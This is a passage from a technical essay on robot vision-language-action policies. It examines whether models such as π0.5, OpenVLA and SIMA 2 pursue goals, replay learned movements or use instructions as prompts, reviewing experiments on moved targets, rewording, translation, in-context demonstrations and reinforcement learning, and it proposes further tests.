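If success stayed at 70% as the matches became more distant, we could say that the policy generalises well beyond its examples. If it fell steeply, most of the apparent generalisation would depend on near matches. This comparison would require no new training and would be more informative than a single success rate for "unseen" tasks.

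It would still leave the cause open, since tasks with distant matches may also be harder. To settle the air-fryer case, developers would have to train the model again without the close matches, which here means the DROID clips, the home episodes and any similar human videos. They would need a second model without an equal amount of unrelated data, as in the experiment with the most varied fifth. The effect of the matches would then be

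effect = success without unrelated data − success without close matches

If π0.7 relies on recalling similar examples, removing the air-fryer clips from its training data should make it much worse at the task, because it would have nothing similar left to draw on. If it combines more general skills, it should lose little, since it would still have plenty of practice with drawers, baskets and vegetables. A third model, trained with the air-fryer clips but without most examples of opening drawers, would provide a further check. If the task depends on combining skills, this model should do badly.

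Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 50% one by the usual statistical standards would take about 40 trials per model. The main expense would be training a 5-billion-parameter policy two or three times. A smaller model might not be an adequate substitute, because it could rely on close matches more than π0.7 does.

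## Does the agent pursue the outcome or repeat a learned movement?

Suppose one robot has learned to go where the apple usually is, and another locates the apple and goes to it. Both make the same movement as long as the apple is in its usual place. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the task, for example by moving the apple.

### What pursuing an outcome would look like

If a robot pursues the outcome "the apple is in the drawer", it should go to the apple wherever the apple is, pick it up again if it slips, and stop once it is in the drawer. It should succeed even when no single demonstration covers the whole route. These are claims about behaviour, and they can be true even if the robot doesn't want anything.

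In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose someone refits a kitchen drawer so that it opens with a push instead of a pull. A system that pursues an open drawer would learn to push it, whereas one that repeats a learned movement would keep pulling.

The answer can depend on whether we count training as part of the system. A trained network with fixed weights can adapt only within an episode, for example by trying something else after pulling fails. Training can adapt further because it can produce a different network. With reinforcement learning, trial and error on the new drawer would eventually favour pushing. With imitation learning, the policy would change only if human operators started pushing and someone recorded them, so the operators would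 be the ones adapting.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues turn goal-directedness into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their measure is high if we can predict a system's behaviour well by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some degree of reliability. It is zero if that assumption predicts no better than a uniform guess. For a single choice among n actions, the assumed policy π_β takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · U), where U is the action's expected success and β sets the reliability. In bits, the score is

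max over β of E [ log₂ π_β(a | o) ] + log₂ n

Suppose the apple is equally likely to stand at any of four spots on the counter, and the robot reaches for one of them.

| Robot | Score |
|---|---|
| always reaches for the apple | 2 bits |
| reaches for the apple 70% of the time | 0.64 bits |
| always reaches for the first spot | 0 bits |

If the apple never leaves the first spot, the last robot also scores 2 bits.

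### When the target moves

Zhang and colleagues ran moved-target tests on six models in simulation, using five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed, so a robot that went to the right object and then dropped it still counted as having reached it.

One condition swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. The other kept the scene but changed the instruction to request a different object, which had been in a different place in its own demonstrations.

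| Model | Target moved: closed at its old place | Target moved: closed on the target | New request: closed at the original target's place | New request: closed at the requested object's training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
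| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly took what Zhang and colleagues call the *scene shortcut*, going to the same place whatever the instruction. The three π models mostly took the *instruction shortcut*, going to a remembered place that depended on the instruction. After a new request, even π0.5 closed on the requested object in 2 of 200 runs.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined whole runs instead in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They changed the scene or the instruction in 381 runs with π0.5 and labelled what the robot did. In 69% of the runs, it performed the original task, another task from its training, or a mixture of trained movements. It followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27%, and stopped moving coherently in the remaining 4%.

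But when Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it, so the robot wasn't replaying fixed coordinates. They then both swapped the objects and shifted them. In all nine of these tests, the arm followed the shifted object that had taken the target's place, rather than the object the instruction named. At the kitchen counter, such a robot would grasp the cup because the cup stands roughly where the apple used to be, and would correct its aim if the cup were a little to one side.

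A test that moves the target only slightly can make a policy look much more goal-directed than it is. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved three objects by different distances and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached all the targets moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. They suggest that the policy first settles on a destination, then uses camera feedback near the gripper to refine the movement. That would explain both results, although they have not tested it directly.

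### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

The agent may return to the old place because its network no longer encodes where the object is. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name drew on each part of the camera image. They did this using *attention*, the weights that determine how strongly each token in a transformer draws on the others.

In PaliGemma, the image-and-text model from which all three π models started, attention follows an object that has moved. The same is true of π0.5. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from zero to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not follow the bottle. This difference existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so it must have arisen in the earlier robot training.

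π0.5 thus appears to locate the bottle while its arm usually goes elsewhere. But attention doesn't show whether the location affects the movement, so Zhang and colleagues also blocked the routes by which the instruction reaches the arm. In the *grounding pathway*, image tokens draw on the words, and the action tokens then draw on those image tokens. In the *direct pathway*, the action tokens draw on the words without going through the image. Blocking either one leaves the picture and the instruction unchanged.

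| Pathway blocked in π0.5 | Runs that reached the moved target, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| none | 29 |
| grounding | 0 |
| direct | 64 |
| both | 4 |

(The baseline is lower than the 21% above because this count excludes runs in which the target stood where another task's target had stood in training.)

In π0.5, the instruction therefore helps the arm reach the object when it acts through the image, but draws the arm to the object's old place when it acts through the direct pathway. In the original scenes both effects lead to the same spot, and π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct pathway blocked. Blocking the pathways in π0 produced no comparable gain, which fits π0's weaker attention to moved objects.

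This suggested a remedy that needs no further training. *Pathway-Separated Guidance* computes the velocity v that π0.5 predicts in flow matching, then computes it again with each pathway blocked. The differences are the grounding effect v_g and the direct effect v_d, and the corrected velocity is

ṽ = v + a · v_g − b · v_d

Zhang and colleagues set a to 5 and b to 1. For grounding, they blocked only the main camera's access to object names.

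Suppose the apple has moved to the right and the policy predicts a velocity of −4, which would move the arm left, towards the apple's old place. With grounding blocked, the prediction is −5, so v_g is +1. With the direct pathway blocked, it is −1, so v_d is −3. The corrected velocity is −4 + 5 + 3 = +4, towards the apple. The Counterfactual Action Guidance described earlier instead amplifies the instruction's whole effect. If the prediction without any instruction is −2, a guidance strength of 1.5 gives −2 + 1.5 × (−2) = −5, which moves the arm faster in the wrong direction.

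In the Object suite with exchanged positions, separating the pathways raised how often π0.5 reached the target from 22% to 53% and its success rate from 17% to 41%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Amplifying the whole instruction did not improve success in the exchanged scenes, which was 16%. For alphabet soup, it cut correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50.

These gains show that π0.5 often has the motor skill to reach a moved object even when it fails to do so. The correction didn't help with the BBQ sauce bottle, which attention to the words "BBQ sauce" barely distinguished from other objects. The researchers chose the guidance strengths using starting positions that they later included in the evaluation, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

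Chen and colleagues intervened more crudely, replacing π0.5's internal representation of the image and instruction with one from a different task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none when they left the original representation in place. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement came from a different scene and did not update as the arm moved. The change of destination fits the view that the representation selects a learned movement, but a policy that pursued whatever goal it represented could also change direction.

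### Demonstrations with the object in different places

The imitation loss doesn't penalise an agent for memorising a location if that location is right in every recording. Chen and colleagues found that more demonstrations of the same kind don't help. When they increased the LIBERO data from 25% to 100% of the original, success in scenes with exchanged objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks.

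They then collected recordings in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes. On a real UR5e arm, they trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations of putting an object in a box, either all in one layout or spread across four. At positions absent from the training layouts, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the four-layout policy in 30. That number rose to 35 when each training update also paired demonstrations of the same instruction from different layouts.

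The camera image has to show which movement is right. In one simulated version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the *original* tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring the scenes left to right caused almost no loss.

The training also taught the robot to adapt mainly to what had varied. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, the retrained policy rarely repeated the old placement when given a new destination. But when the instruction named an object other than the bowl, the policy still picked up the bowl, which is the object in every instruction of that suite. An agent can therefore pursue the right destination with the wrong object, so tests that only move the target can't show that the whole instruction works as a goal.

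### Joining parts of different demonstrations

Suppose some recordings show a robot moving an apple from the fridge to the counter, and others show it moving an apple from the counter to the drawer. No recording starts at the fridge and ends at the drawer. A robot that is trying to get the apple into the drawer should join the two parts. Researchers call this *stitching*.

Relabelled imitation takes the current state and the goal from the same recording. If one recording goes from the fridge to the counter and another from the counter to the drawer, the agent learns both routes but never trains on starting at the fridge with the drawer as the goal. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024), Raj Ghugare and colleagues show that handling this new pair is a different kind of generalisation from handling more examples of the pairs already in the data, so a larger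 dataset or network doesn't guarantee it.

Some reinforcement learning methods join the parts through the Q-function. They update the value of each action from the best value available in the state it leads to:

Q(s, a, g) ← r_g(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and carrying the apple from the counter to the drawer has a value of 1 for the drawer goal. Bringing the apple from the fridge to the counter then has a value of 0.9 for that goal, even though no recording contains both movements. This works only if the recordings share the state between the two movements and the value estimates at that state are accurate.

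Ghugare and colleagues built datasets to test for stitching, or joining parts of different recordings, and found that the supervised methods failed. To address this, they looked for places where two recordings pass through similar states and gave the earlier part of one recording a goal from the later part of the other. This helped the supervised methods join the parts. In the kitchen, the fridge recording would also serve as practice for getting the apple to the drawer.

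An imitation-trained robot may still combine movements it learned separately, because a network can generalise even when no proof guarantees that it will. π0.7's shirt folding on unfamiliar arms may be an example, if it combined folding from one robot with a grasp from another. But in the longer LIBERO tasks, Chen and colleagues occasionally saw π0.5 combine pieces of different demonstrations without doing what the new instruction required.

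### Knowing when to stop

A robot that repeats a learned movement stops when the movement ends, whereas one that pursues an outcome should stop when the outcome has been reached. The two usually happen at the same time. RT-2 learned when to signal the end of an episode by imitating recordings. If the task is to put an apple in a drawer, it could base the signal on seeing the apple in the drawer, or on seeing the arm in the position where recordings usually end.

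An experimenter could test this by taking the apple out of the robot's gripper on the way to the drawer. A robot that tracks the outcome should go back for the apple, while one that tracks the movement may finish the motion with an empty gripper and signal that it is done. Another test would start with the apple already in the drawer, where the right response is to do nothing.

SIMA 2's developers trained it on examples of doing nothing after finishing a task, and changed how their software detects success. Many of the game tests check for text on the screen, and SIMA 1 could pass as soon as the right text appeared. In the newer tests, the text often has to stay for several seconds, so an agent that opens the correct menu by accident and immediately leaves it will fail such a test.

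Other tests give the agent the next instruction only once it has completed the current one. *SIMA 2* explains that its limit on actions after success tests whether the agent recognises completion and whether a user could give it several tasks in a row. But a run could fail either because the agent never did the task or because it did the task and kept acting. A separate stopping rate, counting only runs that reached the outcome, would be more informative.

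### Reinforcement learning on the same model

Reinforcement learning would seem to favour the pursuit of outcomes, since it rewards them directly. The usual method for these comparisons is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which lets the policy act and then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Its loss is

L = −E [ min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ) ]

Here Â is the estimated advantage of an action, and ρ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the robot took it. "Clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. If ε is 0.2 and an action had a positive advantage, making it more than 1.2 times as likely does not improve the loss any further, which discourages large changes based on a few attempts. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PPO trains on movements the policy itself generates. The policy therefore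 practices in situations caused by its own mistakes.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with imitation on OpenVLA. The task was to put an object on a plate in simulation, with varied objects, tables and positions. The imitation policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program, and adding more did not help. The PPO policy learned from 140 demonstrations and then practised for rewards of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. The last two columns below give each policy's success rate as a share of its success rate in training conditions.

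| Test | Imitation | PPO | Share kept, imitation | Share kept, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| Two familiar objects, one named | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
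| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the run | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

PPO helped most when the arm or object was in an unexpected position. Liu and colleagues saw the PPO policy recover from failed grasps, while the imitation policy carried on despite errors in its position. They attribute the difference to the planner's demonstrations, which probably never contained such errors. Human demonstrations that include mistakes and recoveries might therefore narrow the gap. The disturbance was also fairly mild, because the object moved at the fifth step of the run, when the arm may still have had most of the distance left to cover.

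Resistance to changes in appearance improved much less. The PPO policy had a higher success rate, but both policies' success rates fell by a similar proportion with the new table.

The test with two familiar objects best shows whether the policy uses the instruction. Training scenes contained only one object and one plate, so the image revealed the task and neither method had to use the words. With two objects present, grasp accuracy was 79.7% for imitation and 82.3% for PPO, a difference small enough to be chance. Both figures are well above the 50% we would expect from a policy that ignored the object's name, so OpenVLA did connect words with objects. But PPO apparently did little to strengthen that connection when the objects were familiar. With two unfamiliar objects, grasp accuracy was 65.6% for imitation and 75.0% for PPO, but PPO was better at grasping unfamiliar objects in general,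 so the gain may not come from better use of the words.

*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), by Haozhan Li and colleagues, describes a robot policy that discovered during reinforcement learning that it could push an object into place, although the demonstrations had only shown the robot grasping the object, carrying it and putting it down. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut". Training found this method because the reward favoured the outcome over the demonstrated method. Once training ends, however, the push may be just another learned movement. To find out, we would need to block it and see whether the robot goes back to grasping.

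The choice of algorithm is less settled. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists SimpleVLA-RL among the systems that use variants of GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt relative to a group of others. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO did consistently worse than PPO in their set-up.

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the location shortcut if the shortcut still earns the reward. Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 further PPO training on the original LIBERO scenes and instructions. Its success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but its scores with exchanged objects and with new tasks all stayed within 4 percentage points of their starting values. In the Object suite, success after an exchange fell from 23.8% to 22.4%. The policy that had first learned from varied layouts still scored much higher on the same test after PPO, at 68.6%. Each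 result comes from a single, fairly short training run.

Differences in the training scenes may help explain why the two PPO studies got different results. Liu and colleagues varied the object's position in every episode, so a policy that always went to one place would often have failed. The original LIBERO scenes change very little, so a policy can get full reward by going to the usual place.

### Varying the training method and the scenes separately

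An experiment could test this explanation by training four copies of one policy. Two would learn by imitation and two by reinforcement learning, and within each pair one would always practise with the apple in the same place while the other practised with it in many places. The reward should depend only on the final outcome, since a bonus for grasping would discourage the robot from finding another method. Each copy would then face the same tests:

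1. Put the apple more than 30 cm from any place it occupied in training, with a cup in its usual spot.
2. Move the apple while the arm is reaching, sometimes early and sometimes just before the gripper closes.
3. Block the usual route, or change the drawer so that it opens with a push.
4. Remove the apple from the gripper in some runs, and start others with the apple already in the drawer.
5. Repeat the tests with "put the cup in the drawer", so that a habit of following apples isn't enough.

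If varied scenes matter most, both copies trained on them should find the moved apple. If reinforcement learning adds something beyond that, the copy trained with it should recover better from the later disturbances, even if both copies had similar practice with positions. A policy that follows the apple but keeps pulling at the altered drawer has learned to track an object and has little ability to find another way to reach the outcome.

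The stuck drawer is the hardest test to pass with a stored response, because the picture may look the same as before and the robot can discover the change only by acting. The test is unfair to a policy that receives only the current image, because it may not be able to tell that it has already tried pulling, so the four copies should have some memory of recent steps. About 90 runs per condition would be enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 30% one by the usual statistical standards.

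## Does an agent respond to wording and examples as a language model does?

A language model usually gives a similar answer when a question is reworded, although the phrasing can make a difference. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its input, draw on facts the prompt doesn't mention, and work in many languages. If a robot's instruction is a prompt, the robot should be able to do these things too. Most current robot policies do them poorly unless their training specifically encouraged it.

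### Rewording the instruction

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, produced 4,092 rewordings of the instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. Success fell by 23 to 52 percentage points across seven policy configurations trained only on the original wording. π0.5 went from 98% to 71%, and the small model VLA-Adapter went from 98% to 46%. Synonyms for objects, such as "cooktop" for "stove", lowered success more than changes to the verb. In 80% to 96% of the failures, the arm took a wrong path, rather than taking the right path and failing to grasp the object. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (September 2026) reported success rates from 51% to 82% on the same rewordings for a newer group of models, though the top figure is provisional.

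Changing a single word in an instruction can greatly change how often a robot succeeds. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". The scene also contains a plate, which might have attracted the arm, but they leave the cause open. In their tests of π0, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised it by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

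These are extreme cases from a search for large differences, and Watts and Cui didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the overall pattern is more informative. Among pairs of phrasings for tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% differed significantly and by at least 18 points. For tasks outside that data, 5% did, about what chance would produce.

Watts and Cui also asked 37 people to watch videos of the tasks and request them in their own words. π0 succeeded in 23% of runs with these phrases and 36% with the benchmark's own instructions, even though this version of π0 had already trained on reworded instructions. The comparison is rough because there were only 12 benchmark instructions.

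If an instruction is a goal, equivalent sentences should specify the same outcome, so the drops count against the goal view, at least for these policies. A defender can reply that the policy pursues goals but sometimes gets the wrong one from the sentence. The many wrong paths in Kim and colleagues' tests fit that reply.

The drops in performance don't confirm the prompt view either. A policy that matched each instruction to the nearest sentence from its training would also fail when the wording was too different. Language models are sensitive to phrasing, but it would be surprising if one that can discuss cooking failed to understand that "hot plate" meant the stove.

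### When the wording matters

*Colosseum V2* (2026), a robot benchmark, reports that rewording instructions barely affected ACT, an imitation policy that probably ignores them. π0.5 controlling two arms lost 64% of its original success with reworded instructions and 72% with no instructions, so the reworded instructions helped it only slightly.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, therefore measured how much each policy needed the instruction as well as how much a rewording cost. They gave the robot the instruction for a different task but still scored it on the original one. The share of its success that depends on the instruction is then

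share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

For the original OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, this is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97%. It is an upper limit, because a wrong instruction can also mislead the robot.

| Policy and suite | Share that depends on the instruction | Change with one rewording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 97% | −38.0 points |
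| OpenVLA, Goal | 100% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100% | −10.4 |
| π0.5, Goal | 100% | −7.2 |
| π0.5, Object | 67% | +1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 2% | no clear change |

Rewording had a similar effect in the last two rows, but for different reasons. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the words on the Object suite, while π0.5 did need them and still coped with a new phrasing, as a good language model would. The losses on Goal are smaller than in *LIBERO-Para*, probably because Li, Tan and colleagues told their rewording model to preserve the references to objects.

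They also checked which rewordings lowered performance most. OpenVLA did worse the less a sentence resembled the training instruction, but its performance didn't depend on whether a person judged the two sentences to mean the same thing. We'd expect this if the policy matches sentences to the ones it trained on. The correlation between similarity and performance was weak for OpenVLA-OFT and absent for π0.5, so the selection view fits the oldest of these policies best.

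A common technique with language models is to ask a question in several ways and take the most frequent answer. Li, Tan and colleagues tried the equivalent with OpenVLA, giving it three rewordings of the instruction at each step and executing whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the other two. OpenVLA succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 48% for a single rewording and 86% for the instruction used in training. Averaging over phrasings helps when their errors cancel, but the errors from these rewordings shared a bias.

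About an hour of further training on 210 rewordings removed the loss. The policy then succeeded in 84% of runs with rewordings, including ones withheld from training, and still almost always failed when given the wrong instruction. Much of OpenVLA's fragility thus came from training on one fixed sentence per task. Watts and Cui's results with π0 suggest that varied wording in training doesn't always solve the problem.

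### Where a rewording goes wrong

A policy given an unfamiliar instruction may match it to the wrong task, or match it to the right task but produce the wrong movement. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) used the same camera image to compare the action a policy predicted from a reworded instruction with those it predicted from the ten original instructions. The closest match was the correct task 94% of the time for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% for random guessing. SmolVLA completed only 4% of tasks when the instructions were reworded, so it often began with roughly the right action and still failed.

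Yin and Zhang then tested VLA-Adapter, in which a lightly modified language model passes its internal features to a separate action network. Just before the last block of that network, they replaced the features from the reworded sentence with those from the original. Success rose from 60% to 96%. They conclude that the model had retained the correct task despite the rewording. But the replacement features themselves identified the task, so the result shows only that the action network works well when it gets familiar features.

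Another of their experiments is better evidence. They used eight tasks to estimate 32 directions in which the features of reworded sentences differ from those of the originals, then removed the components along those directions from the features for the other two tasks. In 20 runs, success rose from 55% to 90%. The edit adds no information about which task is correct, so the reworded sentences' features must already have contained it. If the result holds up in larger tests, VLA-Adapter's language model captures the meaning of many rewordings, but its action network depends on how that meaning is usually encoded.

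Jiang and colleagues also found, in four other policies, that replacing a noun in the instruction generally reduced success on the original task less than replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence. If the policies treated the instruction as a goal, naming the wrong object should reduce success at least as much as a random sentence does. A familiar sentence pattern evidently helped these policies even when the sentence named the wrong object.

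### Learning from examples in the context

*In-context learning* means learning a task from examples in the prompt. Robot policies usually train on the current observation and an instruction, without a recording of another attempt, so the imitation loss does not train them to learn from one. Consistent with this, *RICL* (2025) reports that ordinary VLA training does not produce in-context learning.

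*RICL* describes a way to retrain a vision-language-action model so that it can learn from demonstrations in its input. For a new task, a person records 10 to 20 demonstrations. As the robot works, software finds the moments in them that most resemble the present one and adds their images and actions to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. *RICL* reports better performance on new objects, motions and scenes, and a further large gain when the developers also fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations.

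Similar images can come from different stages of a task. A gripper above a drawer may be about to put an apple in or may have just done so. *VICTR* (Clark, Feng and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds a network that estimates how far the robot has got through the task, and uses the estimate to choose matching pieces of a demonstration. On unfamiliar real-world tasks, a version of π0.5 trained to use such examples succeeded in 24% of runs, compared with 6% for an ordinary fine-tuned π0.5.

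Poorly matched demonstrations can also make a robot perform worse. According to *ICI-VLA* (2026), they can interfere with how the robot predicts actions, so the method cuts long recordings into short labelled pieces. Language models need less of this preparation, partly because their examples are text, like their answers.

An example can even replace the text instruction. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes LingBot-VA 2.0, which can take a video of a person doing the task instead. The developers fine-tuned it on 60 demonstrations of putting cups and a pear on plates, then showed it videos of four new combinations. They present the results as a demonstration and report no success rates.

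All these systems were trained to use examples. *When Does Retrieval Help?* (2026) describes separate research on whether existing VLAs can benefit from demonstrations without such training. If they can, this would support the prompt view more strongly, because the ability would have come from the pretrained model. In systems like the one in *RICL*, the policy may be copying the retrieved actions with small corrections. That would easily fit the selection view, since the demonstrations would add new behaviours to choose from.

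### Other languages, emojis and sketches

*SIMA 2* reports that its agent can follow commands in French, German and Mandarin, although the agent's gameplay training used only English instructions. When a user sent an axe emoji and a tree emoji, the agent chopped down a tree. It did the same when given a sketch of a tree and asked to find such an object and interact with it appropriately. The agent could not have learned any of this from the words in its gameplay annotations.

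These are selected examples, however, and *SIMA 2* gives no success rates for them. Chopping trees is also common in such games. A better test would start the agent many times from the same spot, with a tree and a rock in view, and vary only the second emoji.

Most robot policies tested on instructions in other languages do badly. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated the LIBERO instructions into nine languages. On the Goal suite, the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fell from about 98% in English to between 6% and 17%. A policy that ignored the instructions could reach 10%.

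*Beyond English* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared policies built on different pretrained models. The table shows how many percentage points each policy lost on the Goal suite relative to English.

| Policy | Chinese | French | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | −78.0 | −84.5 | −85.5 | −85.0 |
| π0.5, with English key words left in | −17.0 | −28.0 | −33.5 | – |
| Cosmos Policy | −89.0 | −46.5 | −87.5 | −87.5 |
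| Qwen3-VL with a GR00T-style action module | −2.0 | −87.0 | −75.0 | −92.5 |

The Qwen-based policy handled Chinese almost as well as English, although its robot training contained no Chinese. Its pretrained model had learned from a large amount of Chinese text and images, so an ability from pretraining carried over to controlling the robot arm. This is some of the best evidence from any robot policy for the prompt view. But the same policy failed almost completely in French, which its pretrained model also covers to some extent. In one run, a related policy received the French for "turn on the stove" and put the bowl on the plate instead.

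π0.5 recovered most of its performance when a translated sentence kept a few English verbs and nouns. It evidently relied on those words much more than on the sentence around them. That could mean it understood them and guessed the rest, or that they worked as labels for trained behaviours.

Chen, Li and colleagues then trained the Qwen-based policy on translated questions about pictures alongside its robot data, with an extra loss that made the features of translated sentences more similar to those of the English ones. Success on the Goal suite rose from 10.5% to 77.5% in French and from 22.5% to 92% in Arabic. The policy had learned the languages from questions about pictures and used them to control an arm, which is hard to explain if each instruction is only a label for a demonstration. But *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a policy built on Cosmos3 didn't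 follow Greek at all without Greek demonstrations, and barely followed it with Greek demonstrations alone.

### Keeping what the pretrained model knew

Gemini could barely play the games without gameplay training, but that training cost SIMA 2 some of its knowledge. *SIMA 2* gives the losses after each stage of training, as a percentage of the original model's score:

| Benchmark | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
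|---|---|---|
| Code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Hard science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The average loss was about 15% at both stages, but reinforcement learning doubled the loss in code while recovering part of the loss in mathematics. Neither skill may matter to a player who wants help gathering berries. The benchmarks also test only whether the agent can answer in text, not whether it uses the same knowledge when it chooses a key press.

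The SIMA 2 and RT-2 teams tried to limit such losses by mixing general data into the training, and the π\*0.6 and π0.7 teams used knowledge insulation. InstructVLA (2025) uses mixed training data and adds separate small sets of parameters for language and for action.

Protecting the pretrained model during fine-tuning isn't enough by itself to make an agent handle reworded instructions. Kim and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 in which only the action expert was fine-tuned. Its score fell from 79% to 39% when they reworded the instructions, a larger drop than the fully fine-tuned version's. VLA-Adapter, whose language model changes very little in training, had the largest drop. Perhaps both models kept their knowledge of language, but the part that produces actions hadn't learned to use it properly.

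### Changing features inside the network

Researchers can sometimes change a language model's output by finding a direction in its internal features that corresponds to some concept and pushing the features along it. If h is the list of numbers at one point in the network, d the direction and α the strength, the new features are

h′ = h + α · d

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a real UR5 arm, without further training. According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), such interventions can change the speed and height of a movement. The 2026 paper's own method starts from features the researchers name in advance, which makes it easier to check whether the intervention had the intended effect.

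This shows that a technique from language models carries over to robots, but changes in speed and height fit all three views, since a robot could lift an apple higher while pursuing a goal, following a prompt or repeating a learned movement. A more informative test would be to find a direction for "drawer" and add it while the instruction is "pick up the apple". If the arm then went to the drawer wherever the drawer was, and tried again after a failed pull, the direction would be acting like a goal. If the arm went to where the drawer had been in training, the direction would be selecting a movement.

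### A test with an invented word

A language model can use a word it has never seen if the prompt defines it. Robot researchers could use this to test the prompt view directly, with an apple and a cup on a counter and a policy that reliably picks up either when asked in ordinary words:

1. Give the instruction "A dax is a cup and a wug is an apple. Pick up the dax."
2. Swap the definitions in half of the runs, and vary their order and the positions of the objects. Every instruction then mentions both objects, so reacting to a familiar noun isn't enough.
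3. Ask the policy's own language model, in text, which object is the dax.
4. Repeat the test with a short recording of someone picking up the dax in place of the definition.

The policy must not have trained on definitions of this kind. A robot that chose between the objects at random would get 26 or more of 40 runs right only about 4% of the time.

If the robot usually took the right object, it would be using its instruction as a language model uses a prompt, because no recorded behaviour is paired with the word "dax". It could still treat the cup as a goal once it had worked out what the word meant, and the researchers could test that by moving the cup during the run. If the text answer was right but the arm chose at random, the language model would still understand the word, but the arm would not be using that understanding. If the text answer was also wrong, robot training had probably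 damaged the ability, which the researchers could check by giving the same question to a copy of the model saved before that training.

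## When a second model writes the instructions

A policy that can't work out what "I'm hungry" calls for may still manage "pick up the apple". Many robot systems therefore add a second, slower model above the policy. This upper model, usually a pretrained image-and-text model, reads the user's request, looks at the scene and writes a short command. The policy carries out that command until the upper model replaces it. Write I for the user's request and ℓ for the command. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, describe the combined system with essentially this formula:

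π(a | o, I) = Σ_ℓ π_upper(ℓ | o, I) · π_policy(a | o, ℓ)

The last factor contains ℓ but not I, so in this design the policy never receives the user's request.

### From a list of skills to free text

SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google published in 2022, is an early example. Its robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. A language model scored how well each description fitted as the next step in carrying out the request, and the system separately estimated each skill's chance of working in the current scene. It multiplied the two numbers, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest result.

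Suppose the request is "clean the kitchen". The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.5 and "go to the counter" 0.3. The sponge is out of reach, so picking it up has a 10% chance of success, while going to the counter has a 90% chance. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first.

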